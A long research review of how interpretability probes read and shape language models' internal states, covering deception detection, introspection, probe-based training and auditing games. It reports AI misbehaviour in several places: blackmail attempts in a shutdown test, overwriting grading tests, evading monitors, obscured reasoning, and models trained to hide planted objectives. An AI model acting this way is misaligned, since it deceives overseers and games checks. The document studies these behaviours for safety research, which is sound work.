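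$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say, now or later, in an average context.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the "spider" component of the activations with the "ant" component, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. This is stronger evidence than an AUC,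 because a swap that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce the number of legs on an ant.

Gurnee and colleagues found that most of a concept's representation had little effect on what the model could report. The component identified by the lens accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance. When the model was asked to think of an item and name it, swapping in another item's component put that item among the model's top five answers 59% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation did so only 5% of the time. A probe could therefore read a concept accurately from activations that have almost no influence on the model's report.

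Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but the model relied on it only for the question about authors.

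Another experiment examined a model's recognition that it is being tested, an internal state that matters for safety. In an invented scenario, Sonnet 4.5 read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early on. In 180 runs, the model never tried blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 words like these, the model called the scenario a test in 3% of runs and tried blackmail in 13 out of 180, or 7%.

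The model's representation of being in a test therefore seems to have influenced what it did, although removing so many directions at once could have disturbed other things too. The model still refused to blackmail in the great majority of attempts, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognising the test.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens can miss things. It can identify only concepts that have a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. Well-practised behaviour may also bypass the representations that the lens reads, as continuing the Spanish passage did, so the lens might miss habitual misconduct.

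### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation a belief. Each is a matter of degree:

| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence in their review |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on questions where the model should know the answer | Probes did well on simple facts, but other properties coincided with truth |
| Coherence | The readings stay consistent when a sentence is reworded, negated or combined with another | Two well-known methods failed on negations |
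| Uniformity | The same way of reading the representation works across subjects | The direction for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief when producing its output | Some interventions worked, but no general test exists |

No single criterion is enough to identify what a model believes. For example, a list of what most Westerners believe could be perfectly coherent without being the model's own view. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, which excludes many that people most want to ask, such as whether a particular economic theory is right.

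Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though beliefs can be false. They compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We have to assume that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, before we can work out what the words mean and discover any mistakes.

With people, economists can often avoid looking inside the head. Suppose someone states a probability x for a claim, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the person privately thinks the probability is q, the expected payment is

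$$1 - q(1-q) - (x-q)^2$$

This is highest when x equals q, so a person who wants money does best by telling the truth. A language model can't receive the money and might not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore think researchers should use the model's internals, to which they have unusually complete access. Their other reason was that language models offered little behaviour to interpret, because they only produced text and did not make long-term plans. That reason was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, because coding agents now leave long records of their actions.

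The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a system could have a belief without representing it internally. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. In his view, if this works reliably across many situations, the system has those beliefs, whatever is inside it. He recalled a designer who said that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. This description helped predict the program's play, although no line of the program explicitly represented that thought.

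If Dennett is right, a probe can miss a belief that the model really has, and no probe can settle what a model believes. Probes could still provide useful evidence, because the pattern that makes up a belief includes what the model would do in untested situations, and the model's internals may help to predict that.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, is more hopeful about measuring internal states. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that researchers should aim to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting the door to be open. The long-term goal is what he calls "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of everything relevant that an AI system believes, wants or intends.

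Current tools mostly find concepts rather than propositions. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model has combined them. The lens showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and also when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and report it as real. An auditor could not tell from the word alone whether a model was recognising a deception or planning one.

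### The shortage of known lies

Testing a deception detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack such examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, which means trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

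Behaviour that misleads people is not always strategic. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex.

Smith and colleagues discuss a harder case, a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It might have planned to get around the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. The summaries would look the same in either case.

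Role play makes labelling even harder, because a model that thinks it is writing fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the president a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK would label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher was.

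Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the claim was false but sincere. After MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. A researcher who labels a statement a lie because it contradicts what the model said elsewhere has to assume that the model's belief stayed the same.

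Many test sets rely on that assumption. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one in which the model answers multiple-choice questions after a prompt that makes a correct answer seem dangerous. An answer counts as deceptive if it contradicts the model's earlier answer. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this test, since revised, on Gemma 3 27B. The model often gave a wrong letter but then told the user that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so these answers were unlikely to deceive the user.

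Examples of lies in general are easier to collect than examples of strategic deception, but labelling a statement as a lie still requires knowing that the speaker believes it to be false. Researchers can also label examples using the model's reasoning text, which Smith and colleagues consider sound for current models when the text states an intention to deceive. However, this method would label deception as honest whenever the model didn't write down its intention. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising the written plan, which an auditor could have read anyway.

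Other researchers use a second model to label responses. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones. This gives cleaner labels but also removes the cases where an auditor would most need a detector.

### Asking the model

A much simpler way to learn about a model's internal states is to ask it. However, a model can give a correct answer without having examined itself. For example, it may describe itself as a language model because it was trained to.

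Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state, so that changing the state would change the report. The state must influence the report internally, so a model that infers its state from its own earlier output does not qualify. The model must also in some sense register the state before describing it, so having an impulse to say "love" and then saying it is not enough.

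*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. Models trained to predict their own behaviour have done so better than other models could, which suggests they have some private information. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) raises the further concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes.

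Researchers can test whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by adding a state themselves. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning", Claude reported lightning, and it named the inserted concept correctly in most trials. They then disabled 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers, choosing those that carry this kind of information from one part of the text to another. Correct reports fell from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce them.

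This is good evidence that the reports depended on the inserted state, but weaker evidence of introspection, because the researchers had identified the direction by its tendency to make the model say "lightning". They point out that the word appeared in the response only where the model was naming the thought. Even so, the result may reflect something close to the impulse that Lindsey wanted to exclude.

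*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one, models had to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input text did equally well, so the models may not have needed private access to those activations. In the other, models had to detect tampering with their activations, but they could not reliably distinguish it from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models were only noticing that something was unusual.

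*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It changed the activations while keeping the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports a change and where. The two results are compatible because a report can depend on an internal change even if the model can't identify the change as internal.

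A model can also have a state that it does not report. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers inserted what they call a pain state into a model. The state altered the model's behaviour, the researchers could still detect it where the model formed its answer, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, the model reported the state no more often than in matched control conditions, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. A model's denial that it is in some state is therefore weak evidence. Training the model to give the right answer would make it harder to know whether its later reports came from introspection or from the training.

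People have similar limits. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that were demonstrably not the causes.

### The states that researchers measure best and worst

Researchers have had the most success measuring internal states when there is a definite right answer to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein mention Othello-playing models whose activations reveal the position on the board. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and found that 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens output at successively later layers. In both cases the researchers knew what the model had to represent, so they did not have to rely on anyone's judgement about what was in its mind. Researchers can also make precise predictions about the effect of an intervention, such as that the model will answer six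 legs instead of eight.

Belief in simple facts is harder to measure. Researchers know whether the statements they test are true, but they can only assume that the model agrees, and truth is correlated with many other properties. The effect of changing a belief is also less predictable because it depends on the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that more accurate beliefs would help an honest model to inform people and a deceptive one to mislead them.

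The intention to deceive is among the worst-measured internal states. Researchers disagree about which examples contain it, and the same examples often contain an instruction to lie, which a probe could detect instead. Natarajan and colleagues' probe reached 0.984 on a test set of lies that the model had been told to tell. Like a polygraph, such a probe may measure something real that is then mislabelled as deception. Pain is even harder to measure, because nobody knows whether the planted state resembles pain in anything but its effects.

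Construct validity is therefore weakest for the states that auditors care about most. Smith and colleagues suggest improving it by putting a model in closely related situations and varying what it has reason to believe. A model that is lying to achieve something should tend to stop when the lie can no longer work, whereas one acting by reflex may carry on. A probe for intention ought to distinguish these two cases. The experiment would have to be repeated for each model, because the same prompt can produce a lie in one, a story in another and a sincere mistake in a third.

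## What happened when internal states were used in training

Researchers have used probes in training in several ways, with very different results. In one experiment, a model's false claims fell by more than half. In another, a model got steadily worse at arithmetic while its probe score rose almost to the maximum. The difference may be partly explained by how the probe's score is used to update the model's weights.

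### How a score changes the weights

A training algorithm works from a gradient, which records how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower some quantity. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm uses the score of a response y to a prompt x to move the weights θ in the direction

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

∇ is the gradient, here of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the response. A is the advantage, which is often the response's score minus the average score of several responses to the same prompt. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the advantages are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. Training makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely. The algorithm uses a probe's score exactly as it would use a person's, and receives no information about how the probe works.

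A developer can instead add the probe's output to the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda\,p(h)$$

L_text measures how badly the model predicts its training text, p(h) is the probability the probe assigns to the unwanted property, and λ sets the probe's weight. The activations h come from the model being trained, so gradients pass through the probe, and the score can improve even if the model's words stay the same.

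### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Prasad and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model states as fact. They worked with Google's Gemma 3 12B and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as history, medicine and law. A typical answer contained about 64 checkable claims, so checking every claim during training would have been very expensive. Instead, the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check one set of answers using web search, then trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.

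The first probe finds where each checkable claim begins and ends. A second reads the activations across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false. If the estimate is high enough, the system gives Gemma the claim in a separate context and prompts it to maintain, retract or correct what it wrote. If Gemma had given the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, for example, it could keep the year, say that the year might be wrong, or give another one. A third probe grades retractions, and a fourth grades corrections.

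The reward multiplied the relevant probe's score by two other scores, for legibility and relevance to the topic. The original Gemma assigned both, so a response that made no sense would receive little reward even if it scored well on the probe. A good retraction is easier to learn than a good correction because it doesn't require the right answer. To stop Gemma from retracting everything, the researchers adjusted the reward to keep corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40.

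After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model on 999 questions kept out of training. If the original model made 100 false claims, the reduction would break down like this:

| Reason for the fall | False claims removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the model's text lead it to make fewer false claims later in the answer | 35 |
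| Corrections and retractions deal with false claims that still appear | 13 |

Only the first 10 come from a change in what the model writes unaided. The 35 depend on probes interrupting the model as it writes, and much of that effect occurs without training. Prasad and colleagues report in their online account of the work that the untrained model produced 24.9% fewer hallucinations when they inserted its own corrections into its text.

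The system also made 32 attempts at each flagged claim. It decided by majority vote whether to correct or retract the claim, then kept the attempt that the reward probe scored highest. When the researchers left the corrections out of the running text, the total reduction was 31%, about the same as for the untrained model with the probes and with corrections in its text.

Many false claims still got through. The probes caught 56% of those the trained model made. Of the claims caught, the model fixed 22%, properly retracted another 36%, and mishandled the remaining 42%. Overall, it fixed or properly retracted about a third of its false claims.

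The strongest practical result is the saving in cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Their online account puts the cost of the 360-step run at about $2,500, which doesn't quite match, but the discrepancy is small compared with the estimated saving.

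### Whose internal state earned the reward

Prasad and colleagues interpret a probe's output as Gemma's degree of belief in a claim. However, they trained the probes on labels from Gemini, so a high score for falsity means that Gemini would probably label the claim false. Gemma's activations may well reflect its own uncertainty, which would help explain why the probes work, but the labels did not record what Gemma believed.

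The activations contained information that was missing from Gemma's written output. The researchers prompted the original model to rate its own attempts from 1 to 10 and used the ratings to choose among 256 attempts at each claim. Choosing with the probes instead gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher.

During training, the reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, a safeguard that Goodfire proposed. The reward therefore depended on how the copy represented the trained model's text, not on the trained model's own internal state. This is good evidence that one network's activations can be used to evaluate another's writing with little compute, but much weaker evidence about what happens when developers reward a model for its own internal states.

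The researchers checked whether reducing false claims had made the model worse in other ways. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become less informative. Gemini chose the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Most scores on standard tests barely changed, though the score on one general knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

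They also tested, in one training run, whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. Choosing the best of 32 attempts with probes run on the trained model's own activations led to almost the same rates of successful correction and retraction as using the frozen copy's activations. The probe that flags false claims was never a training target, and 85% of the claims it flagged in the trained model's answers were false.

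Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes, but accept that this might change with more training. Finding out how much the frozen copy contributed would require an otherwise identical run in which the probes read the trained model. Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final counts of false claims. The probes could have learned any systematic mistake in its verdicts, and the same mistake would have made the results look better. The researchers audited the verdicts by hand to reduce this risk.

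### A more accurate judge can be a worse teacher

A probe can also read a model other than the one being trained. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used small frozen models to judge answers to science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, such as mentioning a particular mechanism. A probe on the judge's activations estimated whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of these estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the probe's training labels for about $2.43.

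The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with probes on judges of four sizes. They measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of answers by agreement with GPT-4o (where 1 is perfect), and GPT-4o also marked the trained models:

| Size of the judge | Probe's agreement with GPT-4o | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
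| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The model scored 0.232 before training, so every probe helped, but the most accurate one helped least. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger judges scored too many answers near the maximum. If four answers to the same question all score 0.98, their advantages are zero and they provide no training signal. A probe's accuracy in an audit is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is as a training target, even when the model in training can't affect the activations that the probe reads.

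The improvement also appeared in two tests that did not use GPT-4o. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred answers from the model trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge over the original model's in 72 out of 100 cases. The trained model's accuracy on a separate set of difficult science questions rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

### Probes for toxic and harmful text

Two projects used probes for properties that readers can usually recognise in the text itself, which makes it easier to tell whether behaviour has improved. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B to write fewer toxic replies to toxic online comments. They used two methods, only one of which passes gradients through the probe.

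In the first method, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. The probe picked the least toxic, y⁺, and the most toxic, y⁻. Training then minimised

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π₀ is the original model, σ is the function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.1. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves the probability of the other, the bracket becomes ln 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.63. The probe's score does not appear in the formula. The researchers had computed it from the original model's activations before training began, so training could not lower the loss by altering the score.

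In the second method, the model learned to predict toxic comments, as it might if a developer trained it on unfiltered social media. The researchers added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, so gradients passed through the probe. Afterwards they tested probes that they had kept out of training, and also trained new ones on the finished model:

| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
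|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences chosen by a program that reads only the text | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, without a probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, with a penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, with penalties from ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

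The original model's toxicity rate was 22% or 23%. Training on preferences chosen by a probe clearly reduced it. Training on toxic comments raised it, and the penalty only slightly limited the increase, to 35% instead of 38%. Even that effect is uncertain, because the difference is three replies out of 100 and the researchers trained each model only once.

Surprisingly, training on the text alone left toxicity harder to detect in the activations than training with probes did (top row). Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses. But this doesn't fully explain the difference, because the text-reading program's preferences also required the model to distinguish toxic from non-toxic replies. Wehner and Fritz also caution that a model with readable activations and polite replies might still represent toxic content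 that it does not express.

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) started with models that would answer harmful requests because they had never been able to refuse or because researchers had removed that ability. It compared a frozen probe with probes that the researchers kept updating or refitted from scratch at every training step. The probe's score was probably part of the loss, so that gradients passed through it. A further training term kept the models close to their original behaviour.

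With a frozen probe, the models remained useful but their responses were still largely harmful. Both kinds of updated probe substantially reduced harmful responses but made the models somewhat less useful. The models interpreted harmful requests as harmless ones or changed the subject to something harmless, and seldom refused outright. The researchers could still train a new probe to separate harmful from harmless text at every layer.

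This supports Nanda's guess that a retrained probe improves the model's behaviour more than a frozen one. He also expected the model to become unreadable. That did not happen, but it might with longer training or with properties that are harder to recognise than harmful text.

### A probe that failed as a reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford University, used the same probe in several roles. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model combines a few numbers to reach a target. To reach 62 from 97, 11 and 46, for example, it could answer 97 − 46 + 11. A simple program can check any answer exactly, so the researchers could always compare the probe's score with the truth.

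Researchers first trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with rewards from a program that checked its answers. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 55%. A probe on the trained model then predicted, with an AUC of 0.98, whether an answer would be correct. When the researchers used the probe to choose among 16 attempts at each puzzle, accuracy rose to 67% without any more training.

They then made the probe's score the only reward. Over 100 further steps, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. First-answer accuracy, which counts only the model's first answer to each puzzle, fell from 55% to 24%. In a second run, which started from the model before its arithmetic training, the probe score also reached 0.99 and first-answer accuracy fell from 29% to 7%. The probe had been almost perfect on answers the model wrote before being rewarded for high probe scores.

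Yeung and Ramaswamy blame the model's "gradient access" to the probe, but in the sense used here no gradient passed through it. The probe computed a score from a copy of the model that the researchers updated every round, and that score served as an ordinary reward. Blocking gradients is therefore not enough to protect a probe. Prasad and colleagues had a better result, perhaps because their copy never changed, their reward included other scores, or their probes and task were different. These experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

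The probe did no such damage when it had a smaller role in training. In one run, the researchers multiplied its score by the checking program's mark, which was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one and 0 for no readable answer. This limited the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1, however high the probe's score. In another run, the model made eight attempts at each puzzle, the probe selected four for training, and the program rewarded those four as usual. First-answer accuracy was 61.1% in the first run and 59.8% in the second, compared with 58.3% in ordinary training. Neither difference was statistically significant when the researchers counted each puzzle once.

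They also proposed using the probe to calculate the advantage of each of G attempts at a puzzle:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} v_j$$

Here r is the checking program's reward and v is the probe's score. The probe's score for attempt i does not appear in that attempt's own advantage, so training does not reward the model for raising it. The subtraction changes how noisy training is, but not its average direction. This is a standard mathematical result, but the researchers had not yet tested whether the subtraction helps in practice.

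All three safer designs rely on a program that can determine the right answer. A developer who has one needs a probe less, and no such program exists for honesty or good intentions.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether training had changed the role of the probe's direction inside the model. Before the probe was used as a reward, steering along this direction had no clear effect on accuracy. Afterwards, steering at one strength gave an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than steering in a random direction, which they take as a sign that the model had started to use the probe's direction. The evidence is weak, however, because the test covered only 97 puzzles and stronger steering gave an accuracy 5 points lower than the random direction.

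### Penalising a model for cheating on code

Some researchers have tested probes against reward hacking that a model learns by itself. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B was trained to solve problems from the programming site LeetCode and could overwrite the tests that graded its code. It learned to overwrite them within about 100 training steps, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of new problems. Before training, it had cheated or tried to cheat on fewer than 0.1%.

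The researchers used a monitor to flag cheating, then either reduced the reward for flagged solutions (penalty) or removed them from training (screening). With a perfect monitor based on the true tests, the penalty kept cheating at about zero and screening kept it at 0.9%. The researchers also used a probe as the monitor, without passing gradients through it. With the probe, the penalty prevented cheating in all three training runs, but the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs with screening.

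The probe classified only about 80% of solutions correctly during training. Penalties based on an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time worked less well, with cheating averaging 15%. The artificial monitor erred at random, whereas the probe may have reacted to something that comes before cheating, but the researchers could not confirm this. With only three runs of each kind, chance could also explain the difference. In the runs where cheating took hold, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of training.

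*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) combined a coding task of this kind with medical conversations in which part of the reward was for flattering the user. Models trained with the best interventions performed about as well as models trained without the loophole and did not cheat significantly more. Results varied considerably between training runs.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that training against a detector can produce a model that evades the detector without improving, even when the detector is a highly accurate probe or language-model judge. Monitors that gave the model more information during training suppressed reward hacking better, but the model also evaded them more often. The researchers used these findings to build better monitors for medical conversations and biography writing, and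 reduced reward hacking from between 70% and 100% to zero. A detector's design therefore matters a great deal, and one probe's failure doesn't show that every probe will fail.

### Changing activations instead of scoring them

Developers can also use a direction in the activations without turning it into a score. In 2025 Chen and colleagues described persona vectors, directions associated with traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers find each vector from differences in average activations, much as they find a direction for refusal. They can then suppress the trait by subtracting the vector while the model is in use.

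A less obvious method, preventative steering, adds the vector during training. Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune a model on examples that are useful but also sycophantic. At one layer, the developer replaces the activations h with

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

where v is the vector for sycophancy and c sets its strength. The added vector already makes the model more sycophantic, so the training algorithm has less reason to change the weights in that direction. After training, the developer removes the vector and hopes that the sycophancy goes with it. This fits Goodfire's principle of not working against what the training data teach.

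Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the method on three models. Fine-tuning on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector at the greatest strength they tried gave only partial protection, with sycophancy ending at 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models.

The effect on hallucination was smaller, but the same vector greatly changed how the models responded to harmful requests:

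| Model | Hallucination trait, with the vector | Harmful requests answered, without the vector | Harmful requests answered, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 91% | 6% |

In this case the side effect was welcome, because fine-tuning on false answers seems to have made the models less likely to refuse, and the vector may have counteracted that. But the sycophancy vector slightly raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered, from 8% to 12%, and for each model, results on at least two of the three safety tests moved in opposite directions. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and the trait would have missed the effect on refusals. Each result comes from a single training run.

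Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite. During training, it removes the part of the activations that lies along an unwanted direction:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

where v has length 1. With activations (3, 4) and the direction (1, 0), for example, the result is (0, 4). The model has to learn from the examples without using the removed component, which should make it less likely to learn an unwanted lesson that depends on it. For example, someone might remove a direction linked to malice while training a model on insecure computer code, in the hope that the model would learn about the code without becoming malicious in general.

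Neither method gives the model a score to optimise, which avoids the most direct form of Goodhart's law. Both still depend on construct validity, because a developer who identifies the wrong direction will add or remove the wrong thing. Researchers have mostly tried them when training models to imitate examples, so there is less evidence on how they would work in reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding reasoning text

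Rewarding reasoning text can cause similar problems. Mowshowitz's rule was a response to a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They found that training against a monitor of the reasoning text could leave bad behaviour that the monitor did not detect. They proposed that developers instead train only against monitors with access to the model's output but not its reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) tested that proposal by training models against monitors that saw only the output. The reasoning text could still become less reliable as evidence of bad behaviour. Two changes to the training made the reasoning easier to monitor and the models better at their tasks than regular training did.

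Keeping reasoning text out of the reward does not fully protect it as a held-out measure, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. Similarly, in the toxicity experiment, training on the text alone made activation probes less accurate. A developer who avoids training on internal states would still need to check periodically that its audit measures work.

### How the experiments compare

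| What the researchers used | What it measured | Did gradients pass through a probe? | Did behaviour improve? | Did the measure survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes on a frozen copy of Gemma | Success in correcting or retracting false claims | No | Yes: 10% fewer false claims unaided, 58% fewer with the full system | Yes, after 360 steps |
| Probe on a separate small judge | Whether science answers met set criteria | No | Yes: the score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 | Partly tested: people also preferred the answers that training produced |
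| Toxicity probe that chose preferred replies | Toxicity | No | Yes: from 23% to 14% or 15% | Yes, in single runs |
| Toxicity probe as a penalty | Toxicity | Yes | Barely: 35% instead of 38% | Mostly |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | Harmful text | Probably | No | No, though the activations still held the information |
| Updated harmfulness probes | Harmful text | Probably | Yes, at a modest cost in usefulness | Yes: new probes still worked |
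| Correctness probe as the only reward | Correct arithmetic | No | No: accuracy fell from 57% to 32% | No |
| Correctness probe alongside an exact check | Correct arithmetic | No | No significant change | Unclear, but accuracy did not collapse |
| Probe as a penalty for cheating on code | Reward hacking | No | Yes: no cheating in three runs | Mixed: other experiments found that models could evade accurate monitors |
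| Persona vectors added during training | Sycophancy or hallucination | No probe | Partly, with changes in refusals | Not tested |
| Monitor of reasoning text | Signs of bad behaviour in the reasoning | No probe | Not reliably: bad behaviour could continue undetected | No |
| Monitor of outputs only | Unsafe outputs | No probe | Outputs looked safer | Reasoning text could become less reliable |

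## What audits of models with planted behaviours found

Researchers can measure how often auditors miss a hidden behaviour or aim by training a model to have one, then asking people who don't know what it is to find it. They call this an auditing game, and they call the trained model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues ran the best-known early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score responses during training, and trained it to conceal that aim. Three of the four teams of auditors found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. One method used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and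 colleagues report in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that teams identified the aim by inspecting which features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message. A model trained to conceal something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

The game showed that people can find an aim that a model has been trained to conceal. But four teams and one model are too few to show which technique was responsible, and auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the game.

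### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench so that researchers could repeat the game many times. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent and has 56 models to investigate, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour, flattering every user, shows up in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

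The researchers planted each behaviour in four copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They trained two copies on transcripts, 3,000 showing the behaviour and 3,000 of ordinary conversation, and the other two on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then told every model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained one copy in each pair to imitate responses with the admissions removed. The other copy was also given the original admissions as examples to avoid, which made it less likely to admit its behaviour.

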